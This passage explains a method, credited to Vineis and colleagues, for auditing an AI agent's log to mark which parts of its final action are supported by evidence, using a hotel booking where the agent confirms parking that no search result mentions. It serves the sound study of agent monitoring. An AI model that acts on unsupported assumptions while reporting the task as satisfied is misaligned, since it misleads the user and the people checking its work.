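Suppose a user asks for a hotel with parking for less than £100. The agent books one for £90, but no search result mentions parking. The method would mark the price as supported and the parking as unsupported. The hotel may still have parking, and Vineis and colleagues don't try to judge whether the agent's final answer is correct. In their tests, people and language-model judges rated explanations based on these records as more faithful to the logs than explanations from a language model given only the raw log.

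Such a report shows where the agent acted without evidence in the log, but not why. The agent may have known from its training that the hotel has parking, guessed that it does, or lost track of the requirement. An outsider can test the last possibility by repeating the task with a reminder about parking just before the booking. Someone would need the model's activations to find out whether it represented the parking as available when it made the booking.
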